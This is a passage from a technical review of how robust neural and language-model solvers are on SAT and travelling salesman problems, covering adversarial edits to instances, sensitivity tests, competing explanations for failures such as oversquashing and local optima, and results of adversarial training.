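Because the answer was fixed by construction, Es-sebbani and colleagues could also change how a formula looked and check for sensitivity errors. In one test, they shuffled the clauses. Clause order cannot affect NeuroSAT's output, but it significantly affected the language models' accuracy on all four kinds of formula. Though shuffling could lower accuracy, it raised accuracy on formulas with tied variables, perhaps because the original order put related clauses side by side and led the models to commit too early to a wrong pattern.

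Another change was to add filler clauses, which are easy to satisfy, use new variables and are unrelated to the rest of the formula. Adding 25 filler clauses to 75 original ones lowered accuracy on formulas with forced variables and bridged groups, and adding 30 filler clauses to 20 original ones lowered it on formulas with tied variables. Filler had no significant effect on accuracy for implication cycles.

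Filler also makes the input longer, so Es-sebbani and colleagues compared formulas of equal length. With tied variables, formulas with 20 original clauses and 30 filler clauses were easier than formulas with 50 original clauses. Length alone therefore doesn't fully explain the difficulty, at least for that kind of formula. The models also rarely detected that the second half of a formula was a copy of the first half with new variable names. A set of 50 clauses followed by its renamed copy was about as hard for them as 100 different clauses.

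The six fixed wordings gave similar results, but accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model rewrote each clause as a short paragraph of a detective, spy or heist story. Some of that drop may come from errors in the stories. An automatic check tested whether each paragraph was about the right two characters and described each of them positively or negatively as required, and 95.4% of paragraphs passed at the first attempt. The check did not test whether the paragraph expressed "at least one of these is true" instead of, say, "both are true". That mistake could change the formula's answer, so rewriting clauses as stories is less certain to preserve the answer than shuffling or adding filler.

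Average accuracy can also hide sensitivity errors. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) edited logic puzzles by replacing words such as "left" with "right", and used a solver to keep only the edits that left the answer unchanged. The model Gemma 3 27B solved 81.2% of one set of puzzles before editing and 82.1% after one edit, but it got some puzzles wrong that it had solved before, and solved others that it had missed. They therefore also report a flip rate, the share of puzzles on which a model switches between right and wrong. An ideal solver would have a flip rate of zero.

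Thatikonda and colleagues also made single edits that changed the answer. They see these edits as a test of how far models fall back on familiar answers from well-known benchmarks, which would be an invariance error.

### Changing the bias with a prompt

The bias towards "satisfiable" is the opposite of NeuroSAT's. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, August 2026) examined the written reasoning behind such errors. Its problems came from *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from SAT formulas, with more clauses in the harder problems.

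On unsatisfiable formulas, Llama and OLMo models mostly proposed assignments, checked them, and then gave one as a solution. They seldom split the problem into cases to look for a contradiction in each. At the difficulty levels chosen for the comparison, Llama 3 70B was right on 53% of the satisfiable formulas and 16% of the unsatisfiable ones.

Sourav and Balwani then told the model to split into cases, follow the forced consequences, look for contradictions, and answer "satisfiable" only after checking a complete assignment. Its accuracy on a set of unsatisfiable problems rose from 13.3% to 85%, so it could evidently answer correctly much more often than it did by default.

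However, those two figures cover only unsatisfiable formulas, so a prompt that just made the model more likely to answer "unsatisfiable" would raise them too. Running the same prompt on matched pairs would separate the two explanations, because a shift in bias would improve results on the unsatisfiable formulas but worsen them on the satisfiable ones.

### Answering directly and calling a solver

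All the results on formulas above come from models that worked in text. A person with a 100-clause formula would use a program, and language models can too. In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in May 2026, both in text alone and with programs. Their 329 problems are constraint puzzles described in words, such as colouring a graph or placing queens on a chessboard, rather than CNF formulas. A model had to give a valid solution or correctly report that none existed.

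In the second condition, the models could write and run Python programs, with SAT solvers available, for up to eight rounds. The table gives percentages for five models.

| Model | Directly: right yes/no answer | Directly: fully correct | With solver tools: fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0 | 66.9 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.8 | 58.1 | 66.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.2 | 51.7 | 72.9 |
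| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.8 | 42.6 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0 | 18.5 | 70.5 |

The gap between correct yes/no answers and valid solutions appears here as well, and it is widest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran without its extended reasoning mode. Its yes/no answers were 72% correct, only slightly better than the 69.3% it would have scored by always answering yes, which is the share of problems that have solutions.

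Solver tools raised Sonnet's score by 52 points and GPT-5.5's by 14, but GPT-OSS-120B's score fell slightly, from 39.5% to 36.5%. A solver makes the search reliable, but the model still has to translate the puzzle correctly and get its program to run within the allowed rounds.

Pati and colleagues included a problem only if at least one leading model had failed on it, so these percentages do not estimate how models do on ordinary constraint problems. On an easier set of 266 problems, GPT-5.5 scored 87.6% directly and 91.7% with tools.

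Asking a model to solve SAT instances directly mostly tests whether it can carry out a long search in text without a mistake, so it doesn't measure everything the model can do with SAT. In October 2026, an internal Claude model found the core of a new 3-SAT algorithm, which takes a very different skill from tracing 100 implications.

### Tours

In the travelling salesman problem, a small edit can change the best tour without making the old one much worse. If one city moves a distance δ, each tour's length changes by at most 2δ, because two of its edges meet at that city. The old best tour is therefore at most 4δ longer than the new best one. A network that kept the old tour would make an invariance error, but a small one. SAT has no such margin for error, because an assignment that breaks even one clause is not a solution.

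The yes/no form of the problem does have a sharp boundary, and Prates and colleagues trained DTSP on matched pairs of questions, one on each side of it. If the test set also consisted of such pairs, DTSP's accuracy of 80% implies a pair score between 0.6 and 0.8, by the bounds above.

Rotating a map is an easy way to test for sensitivity errors. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) measures the optimality gap of four networks at six angles and takes the difference between the largest and smallest gap for each map. POMO was generally more sensitive to rotation than LEHD, a later network.

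Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, ran a comparable test on language models with much smaller instances, travelling salesman problems of four to nine cities. They presented the problems in several forms, including the textbook wording and everyday stories with the same numbers, such as seating diplomats round a table with as little tension as possible between neighbours.

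An inverted form of the task was to find the longest tour instead of the shortest. Replacing each distance d with m − d + s, where m is the largest distance and s is a small whole number, kept the solution the same. A tour of n cities with length L then has length n(m + s) − L, so the shortest tour on the old map is the longest on the new one.

The table gives the percentage of problems for which the model found the best tour. In the rows marked "code", the model translated the problem into a program that called the solver Gurobi.

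| Model and method | Textbook | Everyday stories | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, directly | 37.3 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, code | 86.0 | 48.9 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, directly | 34.7 | 22.7 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, code | 82.0 | 76.4 | 71.3 |

The nearest-neighbour heuristic found the best tour for 30.7% of these problems, so neither model did much better than it when answering directly. DeepSeek-R1's direct results partly reflect a length limit. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of its failed direct attempts across three types of problem, and 93 had reached the limit before arriving at an answer.

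The inverted problems also test for invariance errors. A model that failed to take account of the word "longest" would return the shortest tour on the new map. Across the three types of problem, only 10% of GPT-4o's wrong direct answers to inverted problems would have been right for the textbook version with the same numbers. Its errors therefore came mostly from failing to solve the changed task, rather than from solving the original one.

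GPT-4o's score on the textbook problems more than doubled when it wrote code, but the wording then affected its score more. It scored 9 points lower on the everyday stories than on the textbook problems when it answered directly, and 37 points lower when it wrote code. The Gurobi solver finds the best tour for whatever problem it receives, so the 37-point drop came from errors in turning the story into a program or reading the result.

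## Competing explanations of why the networks fail

A successful attack proves that a network gave a wrong answer, but not why. Geisler and colleagues hypothesize that NeuroSAT and DTSP were trained on an easier subproblem, relied on spurious features, or both. They add that NeuroSAT may lack the expressiveness to do better.

Fragility does not even require training data, since Lu and colleagues' attacks harmed simple tour-finding heuristics more than the neural solver MatNet.

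The main candidate causes lead to different predictions:

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Spurious feature in the training data | Errors follow the feature even when difficulty stays the same |
| Training on an easier subproblem | Errors appear on instances that the generator never makes |
| Too little capacity | Larger networks trained on the same data do better |
| Too few rounds of computation | The same trained network recovers if it runs for longer |
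| Loss of information in message passing | Extra routes for messages help, although the formula is unchanged |
| Hard instances | Conventional solvers slow down on them too |

Several of these may operate together. For example, a network that runs out of rounds might fall back on a statistical guess.

### What the attacks already show

Difficulty does not explain NeuroSAT's errors on unsatisfiable formulas, because conventional solvers refuted the altered versions faster than the originals. It could still explain the errors on satisfiable formulas, because the attacker is allowed to delete literals, which can remove every solution except the one the attacker knows. According to Mojžíšek and colleagues, formulas of 3 to 40 variables from NeuroSAT's generator have a median of seven solutions. If a few edits removed six of the seven, the formula could become harder for any method that searches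 for a solution step by step. It would be easy to check whether the edits remove solutions, because counting the solutions of a 40-variable formula is quick.

The subproblem explanation needs some refinement, because leaving the generator's range is not enough to make the network fail. Each satisfiable training formula becomes unsatisfiable if one particular literal in its last clause is negated. Altering 5% of the literals will often remove that property, but random edits probably remove it about as often as the attack does, and they harmed NeuroSAT far less. The network therefore fails on particular formulas just outside the generator's range.

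NeuroSAT is also unlikely to rely on simple spurious features, because its training pairs were designed to rule them out. Any spurious feature it does rely on is probably a pattern in how clauses connect. DTSP is more likely to rely on a simple one, since it may use the usual link between tour length and the number of cities.

### What NeuroSAT-like networks compute

Mojžíšek and colleagues studied the internal workings of networks closely related to NeuroSAT. These networks mostly use a simpler update rule and start each variable from its own random embedding. As in NeuroSAT, the embeddings gradually form two clusters that give a good assignment.

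The researchers also counted how many clauses the current assignment left unsatisfied after each round. The number fell steeply at first and then slowly, with occasional rises, particularly on unsatisfiable formulas. They conclude that the networks do something close to a continuous relaxation of MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible.

A continuous relaxation replaces true and false with quantities that can change gradually. In the version that Mojžíšek and colleagues use for comparison, each variable becomes an arrow of length 1 in a space of many dimensions, and one extra arrow, y₀, stands for "true". A variable with arrow y is true to the degree

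(1 + y₀·y) / 2,

where y₀·y is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The algorithm turns the arrows to raise the total value of the clauses, then rounds each variable to true or false. For clauses of two literals, a method of this kind is guaranteed to satisfy at least 87.8% of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy.

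Unlike that method, the networks get trapped in poor local optima, and they reach different solutions from different random starts. A gradual search on the relaxation cannot get trapped this way, because the relaxation is convex. The comparison is still an interpretation, based on the clusters and the falling count of unsatisfied clauses. Mojžíšek and colleagues have not derived the function that a trained network optimises, and they leave that to future work.

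Even so, the analysis weakens the broadest form of the spurious-feature hypothesis. A network that outputs a valid assignment for an unfamiliar formula has done more than classify it by a surface statistic. An attack on such a network might work without exploiting any spurious feature, by creating a local optimum where the search gets stuck.

Deleting literals could make NeuroSAT's final vote output "satisfiable" when no solution existed. Either the vote depends on something besides the number of broken clauses, which could be a spurious feature, or it is too imprecise to distinguish one broken clause in 200 from none.

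### More rounds, wider networks and better labels

Geisler and colleagues found that NeuroSAT typically settled on its answer after about 15 rounds on unaltered satisfiable formulas. On the altered ones, it almost never reached the right answer, and when it did, it took longer. These results are consistent with the edits slowing the search, but also with the edits trapping it so that only a few runs escape.

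Mojžíšek and colleagues measured how much extra computation helps on unaltered formulas. They counted a formula as unsatisfiable whenever the network failed to find a solution, so all the errors were on satisfiable formulas. With 25 rounds and one random start, a network trained on up to 40 variables classified about 84% of new 40-variable formulas correctly, and so solved roughly 68% of the satisfiable half. With 125 rounds and five starts, it classified about 93% correctly and solved roughly 86% of the satisfiable half. Many of its failures therefore came from too little computation rather than from a fixed limit of the trained network.

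However, the gains from extra rounds level off. In one variant, the network converts its variables to true or false at intervals and continues from there. With ten such stages on 100-variable formulas, accuracy was 55.0% with ten rounds per stage, 77.6% with 50 and 77.4% with 100.

Width made less difference. Accuracy rose from 78.2% with embeddings of 16 numbers to 86.9% with 64, but only to 87.7% with 256, which took four times as long to train. NeuroSAT uses 128, so wider embeddings probably would not improve its clean accuracy much. They might still make it more robust, but Mojžíšek and colleagues did not attack the networks.

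Training on larger formulas greatly improved performance. Networks of the same design, each limited to 100 rounds, attempted satisfiable formulas with 400 variables. One trained on formulas of up to 40 variables solved 3.0%, while one trained on formulas of up to 100 variables solved 36.5%. Most of the first network's failures must have come from what it had learned, because the same design solved far more formulas with different training.

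The choice of labels can also cause failures, because training towards one stored solution penalises a network for finding any other. Mojžíšek and colleagues instead used a conventional solver to find the solution closest to the network's current guess, and trained towards that. With the same formulas and network design, the share of 100-variable 3-SAT formulas solved rose from 25.7% to 48.4% for networks trained only on satisfiable formulas.

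### Bottlenecks and negative curvature

A literal's embedding has a fixed length, but the number of nodes that can influence it grows rapidly with each round. In a large random 3-SAT formula near the satisfiability threshold, each literal appears in about six clauses, each containing two other literals. Information therefore reaches it from roughly 13 literals in the first round and more than 150 in the second. The network may be unable to fit everything relevant into the embedding, a problem known as oversquashing.

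Skenderi (2025), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers*, relates this problem to the curvature of the formula's graph. Let i be a literal that appears in d_i clauses, and j one of those clauses, with d_j literals. The balanced Forman curvature of the edge between them is

κ(i,j) = 2/d_i + 2/d_j − 2 + S / (γ · max(d_i, d_j)),

or zero if either d_i or d_j is 1. The last term counts short detours around the edge. A detour exists when another clause containing i also shares a second literal with j. S is the number of clauses and literals next to the edge that lie on such detours, and γ is the largest number of detours through any one of them. Without detours, the last term is zero.

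The edge between a literal that appears in six clauses and a clause of three literals has curvature 2/6 + 2/3 − 2 = −1 if there are no detours around it. An edge with strongly negative curvature is a bottleneck, since many messages have to cross it and there are few other routes.

Skenderi proves what happens in random k-SAT as the number of variables goes to infinity and the number of clauses per variable, α, then grows. The curvature of a typical edge tends to

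2/k − 2.

As the ratio of clauses to variables, α, grows, the curvature of an edge between a literal and a clause approaches 2/k − 2, which is −4/3 for 3-SAT and −3/2 for 4-SAT. The term 2/d_i vanishes because each literal appears in more and more clauses (d_i), while 2/d_j stays at 2/k because every clause has k literals. The term for short detours around the edge also vanishes, because two clauses that share one literal almost never share another in a very large formula. As α goes to zero, the graph becomes flat, with zero curvature.

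An earlier theorem by Topping and others shows that very little information gets past an edge whose curvature is close enough to −2. Skenderi uses it to argue that graph networks have difficulty communicating over long distances, in addition to the usual difficulty of SAT. The theorem is most relevant to long clauses, because no edge in a 3-SAT formula can have a curvature below −4/3, however many clauses the formula has.

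For large random formulas, the average curvature is close to 4/(αk) + 2/k − 2, so it depends only on the clause length k and the number of clauses per variable α. In 3-SAT, it falls from about −0.89 at three clauses per variable to −1.07 at five. Skenderi found that NeuroSAT solved fewer 256-variable formulas as the curvature fell over this range. But the formulas also become more constrained, and eventually almost all are unsatisfiable, so ordinary difficulty could explain the drop instead of curvature.

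After training NeuroSAT and a simpler graph network (GCN), Skenderi also made the test formulas' graphs less negatively curved, without retraining either network. The table gives the percentage of formulas for which each network found a satisfying assignment.

| Test formulas | GCN: before → after | NeuroSAT: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT | 51.0 → 62.6 | 69.0 → 82.0 |
| Random 4-SAT | 18.0 → 37.4 | 43.6 → 68.6 |
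| NeuroSAT's generator | 47.0 → 69.6 | 73.4 → 90.2 |
| Formulas with community structure | 65.0 → 67.0 | 74.6 → 82.8 |

These are large gains, but the new edges also changed the problems. In the published algorithm, every new edge adds a literal to a clause, which can only increase the number of solutions. The main text also mentions deleting edges, but the algorithm deletes none. Skenderi acknowledges that the procedure modifies the constraints.

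The networks may have improved because the added literals made the formulas easier to satisfy. A control could add the same number of literals at random, and a conventional local search could be used to measure how much easier each set of formulas had become.

The correlation results are weaker still. Skenderi multiplied the negative of the average curvature by the number of clauses per variable, then divided by the variance of the curvature. Across the four kinds of formula, this score had a 0.98 correlation with NeuroSAT's error rate, compared with 0.32 for clauses per variable alone. But there are only four points, and random 4-SAT is far from the others, with a score of 612 and an error rate of 56%. The other three have scores of 97 to 125 and error rates of 25% to 31%. Without 4-SAT, the correlation is about −0.92, so higher scores go with fewer errors.

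Giving the networks information about curvature did not help consistently. The best of three variants improved NeuroSAT by at most 1.2 percentage points on any kind of formula. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because giving a network information about where the bottlenecks are does not remove them.

Average curvature explains the attacks poorly, though oversquashing may well limit these networks on long clauses and large formulas. Two or so edits are often enough to fool NeuroSAT, and they barely change an average over about 1,000 edges. Deleting literals from an unsatisfiable formula increases both 2/d_i and 2/d_j for the affected edges, so it should usually make the graph flatter, unless the lost detours outweigh this. If curvature explained the attacks, NeuroSAT should then do better on those formulas, but it does worse.

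### Hard random problems

The 2026 benchmark by Skenderi and colleagues shows how much of the networks' weakness comes from the problems themselves. It uses random formulas and graph colouring problems, whose difficulty researchers can adjust by changing the number of constraints per variable.

Its strongest classical method, focused Metropolis search, picks a random variable from a random unsatisfied clause. It flips the variable if this does not increase the number of unsatisfied clauses, and otherwise flips it with some probability. Simulated annealing also makes random changes, but accepts harmful ones less often as it runs.

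The networks trained on formulas of up to 256 variables. The table covers formulas with 512 and 1,024 variables and counts only those that at least one method solved. The threshold is the estimated highest number of clauses per variable at which a method still solves typical, very large formulas. The times are averages for 4-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables.

| Method | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | 3-SAT threshold | 4-SAT threshold | Seconds |
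|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 71.1% | 15.3% | 3.8 | 8.1 or less | 24.9 |
| QuerySAT | 89.6% | 60.0% | 4.1 | 9.1 | 322.5 |
| Simulated annealing | 95.3% | 81.3% | 4.1 | 9.5 | 13.0 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.8% | 98.6% | 4.2 | 9.8 | 3.8 |

Random formulas stop being satisfiable at about 4.27 clauses per variable for 3-SAT and 9.93 for 4-SAT. At about 9.38 in 4-SAT, the solutions split into a huge number of separate clusters, which can trap a search. NeuroSAT starts to fail at a lower ratio, about 8.1. Between about 8.1 and 9.38, the solutions have not yet split in this way and focused Metropolis search can solve the formulas, so their difficulty alone does not explain why NeuroSAT fails.

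Formula size explains only part of the gap. The thresholds apply to formulas much larger than any the networks trained on, but NeuroSAT solved far fewer 4-SAT formulas than focused Metropolis search even at the sizes it had trained on.

A shortage of rounds also does not fully explain why the networks fail. Skenderi and colleagues gave them two rounds per variable, or 2,048 rounds for a formula with 1,024 variables, compared with 26 in NeuroSAT's original training. Focused Metropolis search could attempt about 100 million flips on such a formula, but each flip takes so little computation that the search still finished sooner than the networks.

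Some problems require more steps as they grow, even for the best method. Focused Metropolis search was tested on colouring graphs with five colours. When nodes had 12.5 neighbours on average, the median number of sweeps it needed levelled off as the graphs grew. With 13.0 neighbours, the median grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes, N, and with 13.5 it grew roughly as exp(0.93 N^0.415). A network that searched in a similar way for a fixed number of rounds would eventually fail as the denser graphs grew, whatever its training data.

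The benchmark also includes a colouring network, rPI-GNN, that has no training set. It adjusts its weights from scratch on each graph to reduce the number of pairs of neighbouring nodes that share a colour. It solved 61.5% of the solvable five-colour problems with 512 and 1,024 nodes, while focused Metropolis search solved 97.6%. This network cannot have learned a spurious feature from other graphs, so its failures must come from its design or its optimisation.

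None of these experiments involved an attack. They show that graph networks can perform much worse than classical search for reasons other than biased data, but they don't show which of those reasons makes a network sensitive to two edits.

### Routing and the distribution of cities

In *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025) varied the training data but kept the networks' designs the same. They fixed a large set of locations, for example 10,000, and drew 100 of them for each training and test map, much as a delivery company serves different combinations of the same customers each day. They compared networks trained on these maps with networks trained on new points from the same general distribution.

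The table gives the gap between each network's tours and those of the conventional solver LKH3, with ten seconds per map. The first figure in each cell is for training on the fixed set, and the second is for training on new points. SGBS adds a search to POMO, and NeuOpt learns to improve an existing tour. "Rotation" and "explosion" are two ways of distorting a map.

| Points | POMO | SGBS | NeuOpt |
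|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.22% / 0.14% | 0.93% / 0.05% | 0.20% / 0.30% |
| Rotation | 1.65% / 1.67% | 0.29% / 0.49% | 0.07% / 0.19% |
| Explosion | 1.68% / 3.33% | 0.76% / 1.47% | 0.54% / 0.55% |
| Clustered | 4.60% / 3.39% | 2.52% / 1.33% | 2.36% / 0.32% |

Thyssens and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of points narrows the gap to conventional solvers, but their results are more mixed. Training on the fixed set was better in seven of these 12 comparisons, and in 13 of 24 counting delivery problems with limited vehicle capacity. It made all three networks worse on clustered maps, where one might expect recurring locations to help most.

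For new points, POMO's gap was about 24 times larger on clustered maps than on uniform ones, even though each time it was tested on the distribution it had trained on. A mismatch between training and test data therefore cannot be the only reason networks do badly on clustered cities. Some distributions must be harder for POMO to learn.

The performance of conventional solvers also depends on the distribution, though less obviously. On the delivery problems, Thyssens and colleagues used HGS, a specialised solver, as the reference. With 0.7 seconds per problem, LKH3 found solutions 0.6% to 3.0% longer than those of HGS, depending on the distribution.

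On one set of delivery problems, SGBS beat HGS by 4.2% with 50 seconds per problem. LKH3 and HGS were within 0.3% of each other there, so a 4% improvement over both is surprising. It would be worth checking that all the methods solved exactly the same problems under the same rules.

Thyssens and colleagues argue that a network should be judged mainly on the distribution it was trained for, because no solver can be efficient on every instance of an NP-hard problem. Geisler and colleagues want a general-purpose solver. This disagreement affects what counts as a spurious feature. If a company's customers never move, their locations are reliable information for a network to use, but relying on them would be a flaw in a solver meant for any map.

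### Experiments that would separate the causes

The simplest test is to take the altered satisfiable formulas that NeuroSAT gets wrong after 26 rounds and run it on them for 100, 500 and 2,000 rounds. If it solves most of them, the edits only slowed its search. If it does not, one could run a network like the one Mojžíšek and colleagues built on the same formulas from many random starts. Success from some starts but not others would suggest that the edits create local optima.

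The same saved formulas could help to show whether the training data or the network's design causes the errors. One could test them on three other networks: a second NeuroSAT trained on the same data from different initial weights, a NeuroSAT trained on formulas from another generator, and a network of a different design trained on the original data. If the errors recur only in the two networks trained on the original data, the data are the likely cause. If they recur only in the two NeuroSATs, the design is the likely cause. If they recur in none of the three, that would point to accidents of one training run. Running a classical local search on the formulas and counting their solutions would show whether the attack had also made them harder in general.

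To test whether a network relies on a spurious feature, one has to change that feature without changing the difficulty of the instances. For DTSP, the suspected feature is the usual tour length for a given number of cities. One could test this without an adversarial attack by generating many random maps of 30 cities, finding the best tour of each with Concorde, and selecting maps whose best tours are unusually long or short. The two groups should be matched by how long Concorde took, and the targets would stay 2% above and 2% below each map's own optimum. A network that relies on the usual length would answer yes too often on the maps with long tours and no too often on those with short ones.

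One could test for oversquashing by retraining the network with extra links that carry messages between distant parts of a formula's graph. Unlike Skenderi's rewiring experiment, this would leave the formulas and their solutions unchanged. A second network with the same number of extra links between nodes that are already close together would control for the added computation. Attacking both networks with the same budget would show whether better communication makes a solver more robust or only more accurate on unaltered formulas.

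## Whether a solver can be both accurate and robust

The usual defence against attacks is adversarial training, in which a network trains on instances altered to make it fail. In image recognition, this tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that this accuracy fell as the attacks used in training got stronger, and suggests that the drop may be unavoidable. Geisler and colleagues argue that solvers for SAT and the travelling salesman problem can avoid this trade-off, because a sound attack provides the correct answer to every altered instance.

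### Why correct labels remove the conflict

Their argument builds on *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), in which Suggala, Prasad and colleagues attribute part of the apparent conflict to how researchers define an attack. Two similar pictures can belong to different classes. A classifier that labels both correctly has to change its answer somewhere between them, and the usual definition counts that change as a weakness. Suggala and colleagues call an altered picture adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a person, would give it the same label as the original. They proved that, under this definition, minimising a weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial error produces a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error, as long as the choice of classifiers is unrestricted.

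The two formulas in each NeuroSAT training pair differ by one negated literal, and only one of them is satisfiable. If an attacker may negate any one literal and the altered formula keeps its old label, as the usual definition assumes, each formula in a pair is a permitted alteration of the other. A fully robust network would then have to classify both formulas as satisfiable and also classify both as unsatisfiable. A network that classifies every pair correctly has a clean accuracy of 100% and an adversarial accuracy of zero, while one that always gives the two formulas the same answer has an accuracy of 50% with or without the attack.

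Sound rules never give the same formula conflicting labels. The SAT rule keeps satisfiable formulas satisfiable, and the DEL and ADC rules keep unsatisfiable formulas unsatisfiable. Attacks on two different satisfiable formulas may produce the same altered formula, but both label it satisfiable.

To make this precise, Geisler and colleagues compare two averages over the instances x that a generator produces. The ordinary risk of a network f is its average loss on those instances:

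R(f) = average of ℓ(f(x), Y).

The adversarial risk replaces the loss on each instance with the highest loss on any permitted alteration of it:

R_adv(f) = average of the maximum of ℓ(f(x̃), h(x̃, x, Y)) over all x̃ in G(x, Y).

The argument needs four premises:

- The correct answer to an instance involves no chance. If an instance has several optimal solutions, the loss treats them all alike.
- The perturbation model is sound, so h always gives a correct answer.
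- Each instance is one of its own permitted alterations, which means that the attacker may leave it unchanged.
- The class of available networks contains an exact solver, with zero loss on every instance and every permitted alteration.

The conclusion follows in three steps:

1. The exact solver has an adversarial risk of zero, so any network that minimises the adversarial risk also has an adversarial risk of zero.
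2. For any network, the loss on an unaltered instance is at most the highest loss on its permitted alterations, because the instance is one of them. Therefore R(f) ≤ R_adv(f).
3. A network that minimises the adversarial risk therefore has an ordinary risk of zero too, and no network can be more accurate than that.

A solver can be accurate without being robust. A network could store the answer to every formula its generator can produce and answer "unsatisfiable" to everything else. Its ordinary risk would be zero, but an attacker could defeat it by changing a satisfiable formula into another satisfiable formula that the generator never produces. Minimising ordinary risk does not constrain the network's answers on such formulas.

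Two of the premises can fail in small ways for tours. The convex hull shortcut sometimes gives a reference tour that is too long, which violates soundness. ConvTSP's cross-entropy loss penalises a network for choosing a shortest tour other than the stored one, although ties are rare among random points.

### Whether a network can be an exact solver

Geisler and colleagues assume "without loss of generality" that the lowest possible risk is zero, but their proof depends on this assumption. Suppose only two networks are available. One scores 90% on clean instances and 50% under attack, and the other scores 88% and 60%. Every label is correct and R(f) ≤ R_adv(f) holds for both, but the more robust network is less accurate.

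For formulas of a fixed size, an exact network exists in principle, because there are finitely many such formulas and a large enough network could store all the answers. That network would be far too large to build, though, since there are more than 10^525 3-SAT formulas with 40 variables and 170 clauses.

A practical solver would have to grow slowly as formulas get larger. Suppose that every formula size had an exact network, and that the network's number of operations and numerical precision grew only polynomially with formula size. One could then convert each network into a Boolean circuit of polynomial size. This would put SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, in P/poly, the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a separate circuit for each input length. Karp and Lipton proved that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, would then collapse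 to its second level. Most complexity theorists think that the hierarchy does not collapse, but nobody has proved it.

NeuroSAT uses the same parameters for formulas of every size. If it classified every formula correctly after a polynomial number of rounds, it would be a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT, and P would equal NP. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 imply exact circuits of subexponential size, which is still far larger than polynomial.

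Geisler and colleagues' argument requires a network that is exact only on the formulas a particular generator can produce and on their permitted alterations, which may be an easier problem than SAT in general. Nobody knows whether a small network could achieve this for NeuroSAT's training distribution. The argument therefore rules out a trade-off caused by contradictory labels, but a network too small to be exact may still have to give up some accuracy to become more robust.

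### Retraining NeuroSAT

Geisler and colleagues tested adversarial training on NeuroSAT. They first trained it for 60 epochs (passes through the data) on 50,000 formulas, then for ten more epochs with 5% of the formulas altered by their attacks. For comparison, they trained another NeuroSAT from the start on 10% more ordinary formulas. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the reported error ranges.

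| Test formulas | Ordinary training | 10% more data | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables, clean | 89.1 ± 0.1 | 89.1 ± 0.1 | 89.6 ± 0.1 |
| 10–40 variables, random edits | 86.4 ± 0.1 | 86.3 ± 0.1 | 87.3 ± 0.1 |
| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0 ± 1.2 | 49.6 ± 1.5 | 54.0 ± 0.5 |
| 50–100 variables, clean | 81.1 ± 0.6 | 81.2 ± 0.9 | 82.7 ± 0.5 |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4 ± 3.2 | 37.9 ± 2.6 | 44.4 ± 1.2 |
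| 100–300 variables, clean | 64.4 ± 1.5 | 65.3 ± 1.6 | 67.0 ± 0.7 |
| SATLIB benchmark | 66.1 ± 3.1 | 66.2 ± 4.7 | 63.7 ± 1.9 |
| UNI3SAT benchmark | 86.0 ± 0.8 | 85.1 ± 0.8 | 86.9 ± 0.4 |

Clean and adversarial accuracy rose together, so no trade-off is visible here. Accuracy also rose on formulas much larger than those in the training set. It fell only on SATLIB, a public collection of formulas, where the error ranges are wide enough that the drop could be chance.

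Adversarial training brings small gains. On formulas with 10 to 40 variables, it removed about 8% of the errors under attack and 5% of those on clean formulas. Half of the test formulas are satisfiable, so a program that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score 50%, and no sound attack could lower its score. Under attack, the adversarially trained NeuroSAT scores only four points more than that program on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, and almost six points less on formulas with 50 to 100.

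The comparison is also slightly unfair to ordinary training, because ten extra epochs are 17% more training, while the larger dataset added only 10%. Ten more epochs on ordinary formulas would have been a better control. If each epoch attacked 2,500 formulas afresh with 500 gradient steps each, the attacks also took about 12.5 million gradient computations, compared with 3 million for the original 60 epochs.

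Geisler and colleagues found that adversarial training with the usual attack budget of 5% of the literals harmed NeuroSAT's performance, so they reduced the budget for satisfiable formulas to 1%. There may therefore have been a practical trade-off between accuracy and robustness at the larger budget. Strong attacks still fooled the retrained network, which Geisler and colleagues take as a sign that it is not expressive enough.

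### The cost of adversarial training for routing networks

Zhou and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness when they adversarially trained POMO, a network that builds tours one city at a time. Their main attacker moves every city by following the network's gradients. They took an already trained POMO and trained it further on altered maps of 100 cities. The table gives average optimality gaps on 1,000 test maps. The fixed attacked maps come from an attack on the original POMO, and the fresh attack targets the networks in each row.

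| Training | Networks | Clean maps | Fixed attacked maps | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original POMO | 1 | 0.144% | 35.803% | 35.803% |
| Adversarial training | 1 | 0.365% | 0.390% | 0.330% |
| Adversarial training, separately | 3 | 0.255% | 0.295% | 0.243% |
| Clean and attacked maps, weighted by hardness | 3 | 0.135% | 0.344% | 0.316% |
| Collaborative training | 3 | 0.118% | 0.236% | 0.217% |

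With a single network, adversarial training reduced the gap on attacked maps from almost 36% to under 0.4%, but made the gap on clean maps two and a half times as large. Many users would accept this, since a tour 0.365% too long is still very good. The clean gap grew more on maps of 200 cities, from 0.74% to 2.15%. For delivery routes with 100 customers, it rose from 1.21% to 1.46%.

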